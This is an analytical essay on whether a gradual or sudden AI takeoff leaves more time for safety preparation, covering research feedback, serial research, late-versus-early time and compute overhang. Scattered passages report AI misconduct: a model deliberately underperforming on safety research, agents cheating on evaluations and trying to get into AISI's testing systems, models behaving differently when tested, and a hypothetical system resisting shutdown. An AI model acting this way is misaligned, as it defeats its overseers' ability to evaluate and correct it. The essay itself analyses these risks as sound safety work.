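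No study has measured on the same scale how much AI helps with safety research and with capability research. TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test of AI research skill, comes closest, since one of its eight tasks involved making models resist malicious prompts. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a LessWrong user complains that AI companies have several benchmarks for automated capability research but only narrow ones for safety. The user also notes that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. If that behaviour is common, AI could help much more with capability research than with safety research, and researchers without a good benchmark might not notice.

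In the invented example, suppose the safety field grows 20% a year and AI speeds up safety research as much as AI research as a whole, with *g* at 0.1 for both. By AGI, the gradual path then has the equivalent of 75 researcher-years of safety work, compared with 35 without that help and 205 on the sudden path. With half as much help, it has about 51. To match the sudden path, *g* for safety research would have to be about 0.22, more than twice its value for AI research as a whole.

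### Research that has to happen in order

Some research may take years no matter how many people work on it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, made this argument in 2022. He was responding to researchers who defended work that makes AI more capable by arguing that it helped alignment even more. They usually appealed to differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

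Soares imagined that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel in five-year pieces, for example by 180 people working for five years. The other 100 are split into four pieces that each take one person 25 years, because each step within a piece depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work, because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year pieces.

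The parallel work is mostly studying how existing AI systems behave, which thousands of people can do at once. The serial work is theoretical, such as finding the right concepts for understanding minds and how they pursue goals. Soares thinks fields often build on slightly wrong concepts for years, until newcomers learn the tools while still young enough to see the problem afresh. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years will not be enough, however many people join. Soares also observed that strong newcomers to alignment tend to start their own line of work, so a team four times as large doesn't finish in a quarter of the time.

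One critic replied that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineering goes much faster when many people join, as it has in wartime. A defender answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to solve it even in principle. Another reader thought a full theory might be unnecessary if takeoff is slow enough, because practical methods that keep today's AI safe could let people use that AI to develop methods for the next generation, and so on.

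That last reply depends heavily on how long each generation lasts. In the invented example, a 15-year chain of research finishes in time on the sudden path but not on the gradual one. A 10-year chain finishes before AGI on both paths, but on the gradual path it ends two years after the first dangerous system. Soares's 25-year chain doesn't finish in time on either path. Serial work is therefore a reason to prefer the sudden path only if the longest chain takes between about 8 and 20 years, and nobody has a good estimate of its length.

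AI might shorten these chains by thinking faster than people, though that is harder to test than its success on problems with a score. Limits on parallel work could also slow AI research. Epoch AI points out that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, workers or ways to divide and combine their work. Dividing and combining work has rarely been the main limit, but it could become so if AI suddenly supplies vast numbers of workers. AGI would then arrive later than the example suggests, and safety researchers would regain some time for work that must be done in sequence.

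### Early growth and later research

The number of years left also affects what people should do with them. The philosopher Toby Ord examined this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. Ord's main reason to wait was what he called nearsightedness. A distant danger is hard to see clearly, so someone who works on it now may choose the wrong problem, or solve one that others would have solved anyway.

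Other kinds of work are worth more early. A group heading in the wrong direction gains most if it changes course soon. Skills and better organisation are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner, and recruits can bring in further recruits. Ord thought that specific research in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research later, while an hour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could be worth ten times as much as usual.

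Serial research is another reason to start early, but it was the item on the list Ord was least certain of. The business examples Ord knew suggested starting at most a couple of years ahead, far less than the 25 years in Soares's model.

A shorter window weakens the case for growing the field. Suppose someone joins the safety field in year 5 of the invented example and recruits enough people that this branch also grows 20% a year. The branch contributes about 79 researcher-years before AGI on the sudden path, but only about 11 on the gradual path, so a good researcher might do better to do research instead of recruiting. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem on the gradual path, because the danger is closer and weaker systems give some idea of what it looks like.

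Ord's advice assumed that most AI risk was 25 to 35 years away, in line with expert surveys at the time. In January 2026 the forum that hosts the paper asked readers whether the past decade should have gone more into growth and less into research. One reader said yes, because the field still lacked the talent its problems demand. Growth and research may not compete so directly, though, because interesting research attracts people who want to do research, as a commenter wrote in 2014. The field's shortage of supervisors supports both views, because having more supervisors now would have required recruiting more people years ago and having them spend those years doing research.

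### Time with capable systems

The gradual path does better if we measure preparation by how long researchers can study powerful AI directly. In the invented example, they have 3.1 years between the first dangerous system and AGI, plus the earlier years with weaker but useful systems. On the sudden path, they have no time with a dangerous system before AGI, and the systems they can study until then are very limited.

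Some research is almost impossible without the right system. One of Soares's readers gave an example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The components of a small network that recognises handwritten digits are hard to interpret, while those of a much larger network trained on photographs mostly make sense. Someone with only the small network could have studied it for years without learning this.

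Capable systems can also do some of the work. Forethought expects a slower takeoff to give people longer access to AI workers they can control. It notes that anyone with enough money could employ as many as they liked, all equally skilled. That would get around the shortage of human supervisors, at least for tasks where people can check the results.

Not everyone gets the same amount of this time. Researchers outside an AI company can't study a system that the company keeps to itself, and MATS Research reports that outsiders have no way to study how companies build safety into their products. If a company uses a dangerous system internally for two years before releasing it, most of the field would get about one of the example's 3.1 years. The unit also counts years when a catastrophe is already possible, so the question of how much more those years are worth than early ones needs separate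 treatment.

### Economic doublings

In the 2018 discussion of Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, a commenter proposed measuring the time available for hard alignment problems both in calendar time and in the number of times the economy doubles. Someone could believe that everything will happen within a few years and still think people will have plenty of time as measured in doublings. Another participant liked the distinction but added that the answer depends on which two events the time is measured between.

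The idea makes sense if AI speeds up society's response along with everything else. A year in which companies, universities and government offices all do twice as much work might allow twice as much preparation. But people don't think or learn faster when output grows, and a parliament may still need a year to pass a bill, so the unit suits AI-assisted research better than politics.

To use this unit, we have to add growth figures to the invented example. At 3% growth a year, the economy doubles about 0.9 times in the sudden path's 20 years. Suppose that on the gradual path it grows 3% a year for seven years and then doubles over the next four, as in Christiano's slow takeoff. It then doubles 1.3 times before AGI, so the gradual path has more time by this measure, despite being nine years shorter. If growth stays at 3% until AGI, as Kokotajlo thinks it might, the economy doubles only about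 0.5 times on the gradual path.

### Both paths in each unit

These figures all come from the invented example, with *g* at 0.1 and a safety field that grows 20% a year.

| Unit (invented illustration) | Gradual path | Sudden path | Which path has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years before the first dangerous system | 7.9 | 20 | Sudden |
| Calendar years before AGI | 11.0 | 20 | Sudden |
| Researcher-years before AGI, per initial researcher | 35 | 205 | Sudden |
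| The same, if AI speeds up safety research as much as AI research | 75 | 205 | Sudden |
| Longest chain of serial research that fits before AGI | 11.0 years | 20 years | Sudden |
| Time with a dangerous system to study before AGI | 3.1 years | none | Gradual |
| Economic doublings before AGI | 0.5 to 1.3 | 0.9 | Depends on whether growth rises before AGI |

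## Weighing early time against late time

The gradual path has fewer early years, before the first dangerous system exists, but more late years, between that system and AGI. Whether the late years make up for the lost early ones depends on *w*, the value of a late year relative to an early one. If *w* is 3, one late year does as much to prevent a catastrophe as three early years.

### The break-even weight

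The two paths leave the world equally well prepared when the late years gained, multiplied by *w*, make up for the early years lost. The break-even value is therefore

*w* = early years lost ÷ late years gained

In the invented example, with *g* at 0.1, the gradual path loses 12.1 early years and gains 3.1 late ones. The gradual path is better for preparation if a late year is worth more than 3.9 early years, and the sudden path is better if it is worth less.

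| Research feedback, *g* (invented illustration) | Early years lost | Late years gained | Break-even *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.02 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 12.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.4 | 15.6 | 1.1 | 14.2 |

Without feedback, a gradual takeoff replaces each lost early year with a late one, so it is worthwhile if late years are even slightly more valuable than early ones. Feedback removes more early years, because it brings the first dangerous system forward, and adds fewer late years, because it speeds up research from there to AGI. So the stronger someone thinks the feedback is, the more valuable they have to think late years are to favor a gradual takeoff.

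The break-even weight also depends on when AI becomes dangerous. If that happened at 18 units instead of 12, with *g* still at 0.1, the gradual path would lose fewer early years (9.7) but gain only about eight months of late time, so *w* would have to be 14 to break even. If AI became dangerous at 6 units, a *w* of 2.4 would be enough.

All these figures are based on the assumption that both paths need the same amount of research. If AGI instead arrives on the same date either way, the break-even weight is always 1, because each year lost from the early period is added to the late period.

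Late time has to be worth more to make up for the lost early time when both are counted in researcher-years. If the safety field grows 20% a year, the gradual path loses about 187 early researcher-years per initial researcher and gains fewer than 18 late ones, so a late researcher-year has to be worth almost 11 early ones. If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up AI research, the figure drops to 3.8. That lower figure already includes AI's help, so using that help as a reason to value late work more would count it twice.

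### Christiano's exchange of early for late time

In 2023 Christiano used a weight like this to estimate how much harm faster AI progress does. He guessed that making AI look a year more advanced right away would bring overall timelines forward by only about half a year, because progress also depends on growing investment, better chips, newcomers learning the field and companies building products. More impressive AI can speed these up, but they still take time.

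Suppose AGI is ten years away, and AI jumps today to the level it would have reached next year. Without the jump, getting from that level to AGI would take nine years, but Christiano guesses that after the jump it would take nine and a half. The world loses a year with today's systems and gains half a year with better ones. If later years are worth twice as much as present ones, the gain equals the loss.

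The answer is sensitive to his guess of half a year. If the jump brings AGI forward by *s* years, the world loses one year and gets back 1 − *s* years, so the break-even weight is 1/(1 − *s*). The weight is about 1.3 if AGI comes three months sooner and 5 if it comes about ten months sooner.

Christiano concluded only that this effect offsets much of the apparent downside of faster progress, not that such progress was good. He thought later time was worth significantly more than early time, because companies and governments put more into safety as the risks become immediate, and the research itself becomes more useful. He thought most of the safety community's work was worth a tenth or less of work done closer to a catastrophe. That doesn't put *w* at 10, because the trade depends on the average difference. He expected that to be smaller, since a few early results may be worth far more than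 the rest.

He thought faster progress had probably turned from good to bad around GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He said that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, AI might have reached its 2023 level by 2018, and the world would have had more time to respond and would have done better safety research. The people he was debating put the turning point at GPT-2, released a year earlier.

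A turning point makes sense if *w* is high, because hurrying uses up years of little value while AI is too weak to teach researchers much, but more valuable years once they have systems worth studying. Christiano admitted that he might later decide the turning point came after 2023, if really good safety work turned out to need stronger models than existed then.

Christiano's recent statements give little support for going faster now. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover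 risk next year at about 10%*.

This is consistent with his 2023 argument, because someone who thinks the late years are the most valuable can prefer a gradual path to a sudden one and still want to slow down once those years begin. His point about theft also implies that late time is worth less if nobody can pause. A company that sees its model misbehaving may be afraid to pause if a rival could steal the model and carry on.

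### Why late years could be worth more

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models when to launch AGI, taking into account the value of studying real systems. Until AGI is ready, researchers can study only weaker systems, and safety progress is moderate. Once they have AGI, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research, which produces what Bostrom calls a "safety windfall".

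Bostrom assumes that progress is very fast for weeks or months, fast for about a year, back to roughly its earlier rate for several years, and then very slow. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to hurry to AGI and then pause briefly before launching it. In one scenario where AGI would have been ready in five years, the best launch date is only 1.3 years away.

Those dates partly reflect Bostrom's choice to consider only people alive today, many of whom will die of other causes if superintelligence comes late. Bostrom also assumed the rates of safety progress rather than measuring them. And his windfall begins when AGI is ready, whereas late time begins with the first dangerous system. Even so, researchers could easily learn more in the first months with any new kind of system than in the months that follow, in which case *w* is not a constant. In the invented example with *g* at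 0.1, the 3.1 late years have to be worth 12.1 early ones in total. If late time after the first year is worth no more than early time, the first late year has to be worth ten early years.

Late years may also be better for governance, because people respond faster to problems they can see than to theoretical ones. In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests. By October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had restricted the agents' internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran and changed how it designs them. It could then resume most of its testing.

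Opinion has moved too. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 forum post, describes researchers as optimistic until a string of incidents, above all a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, made a pause or slowdown seem likely. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow the pace of improvement so that risk prevention can keep up. He gave AI's rapid progress since the summer as one reason. His call falls well short of an actual slowdown, but the head of a leading company would have been unlikely to make it if the danger had still looked remote.

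Forethought expects a slower takeoff to help most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent if they saw them coming. It lists catastrophes such as pandemics first, then extreme concentration of power, damage to public debate and the corruption of human values. A visible near miss with a bioweapon would probably unite governments, but a gradual shift of power towards a few companies might not, since some people would benefit from it.

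AI could also make the response harder. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano described a system that resists shutdown by recruiting human allies and playing people off against one another. Ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the trouble came from the AI, a government abusing it or a technology company, in which case a visible problem would not lead to an agreed response.

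Competition is another drawback of late time. *Are short timelines actually bad?*, a 2023 forum post, tentatively agrees with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that short timelines and a slow takeoff are the safest combination. It argues that time spent demonstrating dangers and trying out solutions is far more valuable than time spent on theory. A commenter tentatively preferred long timelines and a fast takeoff. They agreed that a slow takeoff lets people fix technical problems by trial and error, but worried more about companies having longer to compete and facing more pressure to release unsafe models.

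Another participant replied that it matters which part of takeoff is slow, because slowing down just before the risk becomes large is worth much more than slowing down earlier. In the invented example, that would mean adding a year after the first dangerous system instead of before it. This is useful advice for a regulator, but gradual progress doesn't add that year by itself. With strong feedback, gradual progress is fastest in the years after that system.

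### Byrnes on safety work near the end

Some safety work has to wait. For example, nobody can check an AGI's source code for bugs before the code exists. Byrnes (2023) accepts this in *“Endgame safety” for AGI* but rejects two conclusions that people draw from it.

One argument is that the endgame should come sooner so that the important work can start. Byrnes compares this to having all safety researchers hibernate for some years and then return to work. They would do the late work either way, so hibernating would only lose them the early work. A critic replied that hardly anyone believes the argument in this crude form.

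The comparison with hibernation is right if late time stays the same length. If it gets longer, as it does on the gradual path, the researchers lose early work but get a longer endgame, and whether this helps them overall depends on *w*. Byrnes also doubted that reaching the endgame sooner would make it longer. He thought that judging this requires guessing which bottlenecks will appear in which order, for safety as well as for capabilities.

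The other conclusion is that money and people should wait, since researchers near the end will know so much more. Byrnes thinks they will be better placed in some ways and much worse placed in others:

- They will be short of time, because if they do not deploy AGI soon, someone less careful probably will.
- There may be no time left for serial research, or for building complex tools.
- Persuading the rest of the field takes years more. Scientists were slow to accept evolution and plate tectonics, and some holdouts never did, so a new generation had to replace them.
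- By then, developers will have chosen how to build AGI. If another design would have been safer, it will be too late for that design to catch up.

Perhaps his most important objection is that researchers can see a failure without knowing how to fix it. Suppose they have a nearly finished AGI that reliably deceives them. They might train it until the deception seems to stop, when it has only become better at not getting caught. Or they might work out that the whole approach is wrong when it is too late to start again.

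These objections show that the value of a late year depends on what people did beforehand, not that it is worth less than an early one. A late year might be worth five early ones if researchers already have tools, trained staff and some idea of what to look for, but only two if they must first acquire them. The gradual path leaves less time for that groundwork, so it may lower *w* as well as raising the *w* it needs.

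Alignment research also depends on progress in machine learning. One commenter who agreed strongly with Byrnes still thought that if machine learning had stopped at its 2007 level for 50 years, alignment researchers would eventually have run out of things to do, though the commenter thought the field was very far from that point. *Are short timelines actually bad?* mentions researchers who were learning how AI models work internally by studying two-layer models small enough to run on a laptop. It also notes that the work people can do in advance is usually the most serial.

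Another commenter on Byrnes's post gave a reason to want the endgame sooner. If AI will do most research before AGI arrives, the share of AI research labour that goes to safety is what matters. The commenter imagined that three companies have the strongest models and one of them devotes its AI research labour to safety, so the share is one third. Two years later, five more companies that care little about safety have caught up, and the share is one eighth. Late time is therefore more valuable if it starts while few companies are at the frontier. But a company that sells frontier models would have to use much of its AI labour to make them more capable, so even the initial one third is probably optimistic.

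Even very productive late years may be too few. The AI Futures Project does not think researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI's help. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement. If that is right, the 3.1 late years in the invented example would not be enough at any *w*, and a government should care more about whether it can lengthen the late period than about which path it is on.

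### The risk of living through late time

Late years are dangerous in themselves, so each additional year before superintelligence adds what Forethought calls "state risk", the risk that comes from spending time in a dangerous situation. For example, AI might help people engineer pandemics before it helps anyone stop them, or great powers might go to war because each fears that the other will get superintelligence first.

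We can subtract this risk from the benefit of a late year. Suppose an early year of preparation lowers the eventual chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and a late year lowers it by 5, so *w* is 5. If the late year also adds 2 points of risk, its net benefit is 3 points and *w* falls to 3. The break-even weight in the invented example with *g* at 0.1 is 3.9, so this drop reverses the conclusion.

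Forethought's own estimates of state risk are smaller. Its two authors separately estimated the chance of getting through the next century without a catastrophe of this kind, leaving out AI takeover and extreme concentration of power. One put it at 97% if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 and 95% if that happens by the end of 2045. The other put it at 98.5% and 95.5%. The extra 18 years therefore lower the chance by 2 or 3 points, or less than 0.2 points a year.

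If most of that risk fell in a few late years, though, it could be about 1 point a year, which would lower *w* from 5 to 4 and leave the gradual path barely ahead. Both authors describe their figures as guesses, so the figures are better evidence for including state risk than for its size. Bostrom also thinks the world is more likely to become deadlier than safer when AGI is close. But when he doubled the death rate for the period after AGI becomes available, the best pause got only modestly shorter.

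Christiano's 10% for the coming year looks far worse. At that rate, 3.1 late years would carry a 28% chance of takeover. But only the part of this risk that comes from waiting counts against late time. Much of the 10% comes from the chance that companies build superintelligence within the year and lose control of it. The sudden path carries that danger too, all at once and with no practice, and a slower crossing might reduce it.

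### Safety findings that needed capable models

Nobody has measured *w*, but we can look at what researchers learned once they had capable models and ask whether they needed years of earlier theory to learn it.

AISI's testers found that frontier models cheat on evaluations. In one hacking test that a setup error had made unsolvable, a model kept trying until it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Safety researchers had warned for years that AI might pursue a goal by means its designers never intended, which gave testers a reason to look for cheating. But the alert would have gone off even without those warnings. AISI then built a monitor to count such cases and revised it several times against examples that people had identified by hand, which it could not have done without models that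 cheat.

Safeguards against misuse have improved in a similar way. A "universal jailbreak" is a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. The time AISI's testers needed to find one rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). The testers could still jailbreak every system they tried. Companies seem to have made this progress mostly by attacking and repairing real products, and it is hard to identify any theory predating language models that they needed.

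Earlier ideas were more useful for understanding a third finding. In another 2026 lecture reported by Gibbs, Christiano said that models can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to suit what they think the evaluator wants. The 2023 post on short timelines had suggested that it might soon make sense to call a language model "situationally aware". A tester unfamiliar with this idea could see a model behave perfectly in every test and conclude that it was safe.

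So early conceptual work may matter most for failures that are hard to notice. Without theory, people would still notice a model that breaks into the wrong computer, but not one that behaves well only under observation. Late time is also worth less against the second kind of model, because we learn less from each test.

These cases suggest that *w* is above 1, and perhaps well above it, for finding and repairing visible failures. Nobody in 2015 could have made a 40-fold improvement in safeguards for models that did not exist. If research feedback is weak and the break-even weight is about 1.5, *w* may be high enough to make the gradual path better for this kind of work. The cases do not show that late years are worth four times as much as early ones, let alone fourteen. The sample is also biased, because problems that need another decade of theory have not produced findings yet.

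The problem Ord called nearsightedness also supports a high *w*. In 2013 hardly anyone expected the most powerful systems of the next decade to be language models, so some of the alignment work done then concerned quite different machines. The same could happen again between the first dangerous system and superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at AISI, told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. Three years with a system that people can still check might then teach them little about a later one that is beyond their ability to check. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models are becoming harder to oversee, and late time would also lose value if that trend continues.

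## How overhang can reverse the argument

While AI development is delayed, chip makers keep improving chips and researchers keep having ideas, so developers can use several years of these gains at once when they start again. This unused stock of inputs is called an overhang. If AGI arrives late, after a large overhang has built up, people get more years to prepare before it, but AI capabilities rise much faster afterwards. Someone who accepts that a gradual path brings AGI sooner could therefore still prefer that path, and might even want to move along it faster.

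### Unused chips, methods and uses

The simplest case is a chip overhang. Suppose developers stop training larger models for five years while computing gets cheaper. When they resume, they can do a much larger training run on the same budget and skip model sizes they would otherwise have built one at a time. Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, measures overhang by how far leading companies could quickly scale up training if they wanted to and the rules allowed it.

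An overhang can also consist of easy improvements in methods that no one has found yet. Scott Alexander's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) explains this using IQ as a rough scale. People could probably cope with an AI at IQ 200 but perhaps not with one at IQ 1000, so they would want as long as possible between the two. If researchers have already found the easy improvements, the IQ 200 system can advance only with far more computing power, and giant computers are slow to build and hard to hide. If they haven't, the system might find the improvements itself and reach IQ 1000 before anyone notices.

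Existing models can also have undiscovered uses. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, made existing models more capable. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post from the AI company Conjecture, claims that for several years few people outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique. Christiano doubted that this had delayed anything, because he thought the technique caught on at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it. But he agreed that if people underestimate AI for longer, progress is slower at first and then more abrupt once they realise their mistake.

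OpenAI now uses "capability overhang" for a broader version of this. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from it. In a report on the same subject, OpenAI says the gap is widening. If many companies closed it at once, the economy could change suddenly in a year when AI had barely improved.

A prompting trick can spread in days, while a better training method usually requires a new training run, and chips require buildings and electricity. A chip overhang may therefore take longer to use up than an equally large overhang of methods or uses.

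Some overhang appears even without a delay, because training a model takes far more chips than running a copy of it. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and about 8 to run. On those figures, the chips that trained it could run 1,250 copies as soon as training ended. The commenter added that a model three times as large takes nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run, so the number of copies grows with each generation.

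### What the sudden path's extra years cost

In the invented example, with *g* at 0.1, AGI arrives in year 11.0 on the gradual path and year 20 on the sudden one. Suppose the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years on both paths. It then rises 21-fold by year 11.0 and 256-fold by year 20. If AGI needs the same computing power on both paths, a company on the sudden path can run about 12 times as many copies of it on arrival for the same money.

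Those cheap chips could also shorten the time from AGI to superintelligence. Suppose, again as an illustration, that superintelligence takes 100 times as much training compute as AGI and that developers normally raise training compute fourfold a year. That increase would take about 3.3 years, but only about 1.5 if developers could immediately increase compute 12-fold. The sudden path then leaves nine more years before AGI but almost two fewer between AGI and superintelligence.

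A factor of 12 is probably too high. Until year 20, AI earns almost nothing on the sudden path, so chip makers have less reason to design chips for it and fewer companies build suitable data centres. Cheap chips would still accumulate in phones, games consoles and ordinary servers, but developers could not easily combine them for one large training run. Even a much smaller factor would offset some of the advantage of the sudden path's 20 quiet years.

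### Altman's case for arriving early

In 2023, Altman used overhang to defend building AGI soon. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff would be safer than any other combination of timeline and takeoff speed. He expected short timelines to make coordination easier and to produce a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang".

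He did not set out the full argument, so Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, tried to reconstruct it. They had not spoken to OpenAI's leaders, and neither of them fully accepted the conclusion. Their version has four steps:

1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast one with jumps, because safety work and regulation can keep up and researchers can use each generation of models to help make the next one safe.
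2. A slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so it can be worth giving up some early time to get more of it.
4. People can get through a short timeline and a slow takeoff safely.

Hadshar and Lintz grant that long timelines with the same slow takeoff would be safer still, because people would have as much time during takeoff and more time before it. Altman's case for hurrying therefore depends on the second step, that waiting makes takeoff faster.

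They give two main reasons why waiting might make takeoff faster. One is overhang: chips could suddenly improve, investors could suddenly find much more money for them, or a ban on large training runs could leave chips unused. The other is that coordination might get harder. In 2023 only a handful of companies, all Western, led the field, and most acknowledged the risks. Training also took so many chips that it was obvious who was doing it.

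This resembles Ward's argument with cause and effect reversed, since Altman thinks getting to AGI sooner makes takeoff more gradual. Both claims can be true, but Ward's gives no reason to hurry. If progress is already gradual because of how the technology works, speeding it up might leave less time early on without slowing takeoff.

A commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post similarly objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Another commenter accepted this but defended hurrying, using invented probabilities. In a world where takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, the chance of survival is 1% if companies hold back and 0% if they hurry. In a world where overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, the chance is 5% if they hold back and 50% if they hurry. If the two worlds are equally likely, the overall chance of survival is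 25% if companies hurry and 3% if they hold back.

The calculation assumes that people have almost nothing to lose in the hard world. If holding back gave them a 45% chance there, the two policies would be equally good. A reader who thinks that patient safety work has a fair chance even in the hard world has little reason to accept the commenter's conclusion.

Alexander doubted that hurrying would leave more time later. He pointed out that OpenAI had helped start a race, and that several companies had comparable models within months of its advances. The whole field had moved forward, and no company had gained a lead it could later use for safety work. He also thought that a company that really wanted a gradual transition would release one system, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next.

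### Altman's chips and OpenAI's current position

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. In Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that this would enlarge the overhang Altman had given as a reason to hurry, and would bring AGI closer without adding to anyone's understanding of how to make it safe. Lovely did not expect Altman to raise the full amount, but even 1% of it would nearly have doubled the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment.

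Chips can add to an overhang even while they are in use, because they can switch to other work. If a company develops an AGI, or a much better algorithm, it can quickly move its existing chips over, so a world with more chips has room for a faster takeoff even if all of them were busy the day before. One possible reply is that only idle chips add to an overhang. If every new chip goes straight into training or running AI, developers see what it makes possible as they go, and progress stays smooth. That is a reasonable answer for chips that arrive steadily, but it doesn't account for busy chips being switched to other work. Hadshar and Lintz's reconstruction also supports Lovely, since it lists a sudden increase in money for chips among the things that could cause a jump.

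OpenAI's public position has changed since then. By September 2026 its chief scientist was saying that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed, according to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026). The same month, Altman backed "pacing" AI development and accepted that it would have a downside, Deccan Chronicle reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

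On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each capability threshold. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's statement, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

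Altman and two colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that companies might agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier AI's abilities. But OpenAI's April 2026 principles also include building huge amounts of AI infrastructure, according to Newswav's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI*. If companies cap what AI can do while they keep adding chips, they build up the kind of overhang that Altman warned about in 2023. They can use up that overhang gradually if the cap rises in small steps, but they could all use it at once if the cap collapses because one company breaks the agreement.

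### Whether small early gains compound

Closing an overhang early means making AI more capable now, which also brings dangerous AI sooner. Conjecture and Rohin Shah disagreed in 2023 about how much sooner. Conjecture argues in its post that AI progress looks exponential until a research direction runs out, so a slight gain now can bring the first lethal AGI "significantly earlier". The post illustrates this with a graph in which a small early step grows into a wide gap.

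Shah replied that the step on the graph was not small. It was worth a third to a half of all the time left before catastrophe. On a plain exponential, where capability *C* grows at a rate *kC*, Shah said that compounding makes no difference to the deadline. Two lines of algebra show why. If capability starts at *C*₀, it reaches a dangerous level *D* at time

*T* = ln(*D*/*C*₀)/*k*

If a discovery multiplies today's capability by 1 + *a*, the new time is

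*T*′ = ln(*D*/((1 + *a*)*C*₀))/*k* = *T* − ln(1 + *a*)/*k*

The discovery brings the deadline forward by ln(1 + *a*)/*k*, exactly the time the field would have taken to make the same gain without it. This shift does not depend on the dangerous level *D*. If capability doubles every year, a 10% gain today brings the deadline forward by about 50 days, whether the danger is 5 or 50 years away.

Conjecture answered that the graph was only an illustration. It gave the example of a discovery that brings in $2 billion of extra investment, which compounds at 20% a year and becomes far more than $2 billion after ten years. The amount does grow, to about $12.4 billion. But if the field was already investing $20 billion, and that also grows 20% a year, the extra money stays at 10% of what the field would have invested anyway, which keeps the field about six months ahead.

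#### Growth faster than an exponential

AI that speeds up AI research could make growth faster than exponential, and one commenter thought Conjecture's claim might hold in that case. Suppose capability grows at a rate *kC*², so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and capability approaches infinity in year 10. A 10% gain today then brings every later milestone forward by about 11 months. This is exactly how long the field would otherwise have needed to make the gain, so Shah's rule still holds.

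But the date of the gain now matters. The same 10% gain in year 5 would save only about five and a half months, because by then the field makes such gains twice as fast. On a plain exponential, it would save the same amount of time in either year. Conjecture is therefore right to worry more about early gains if progress is accelerating, although they still bring the deadline forward by no more than the time the field would have taken to make them.

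Shah's rule holds as long as the speed of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is. It can fail if a discovery also attracts people and money, an effect Conjecture emphasised in its replies. If a discovery permanently raises the growth rate by 2%, a deadline ten years away comes about ten weeks sooner and one twenty years away about twenty weeks sooner, so the effect grows with distance. But the deadline moves less than the rule implies if some inputs, such as chip factories, arrive roughly on their own schedule, as in Christiano's half-year estimate.

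### When closing an overhang early helps

Conjecture also objected that nobody can separate closing an overhang from discovering new capabilities. It argued that nobody knows in advance which combination of model and method will be dangerous, so each advance risks producing a dangerous one, and the risk grows each time. Shah agreed that having less time for alignment research is a drawback, but thought Conjecture was ignoring the benefit of smaller overhangs.

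One commenter on the Conjecture post set out when closing an overhang early is clearly good:

- Someone would almost certainly close it later anyway.
- Investors don't spend more because of the impressive results.
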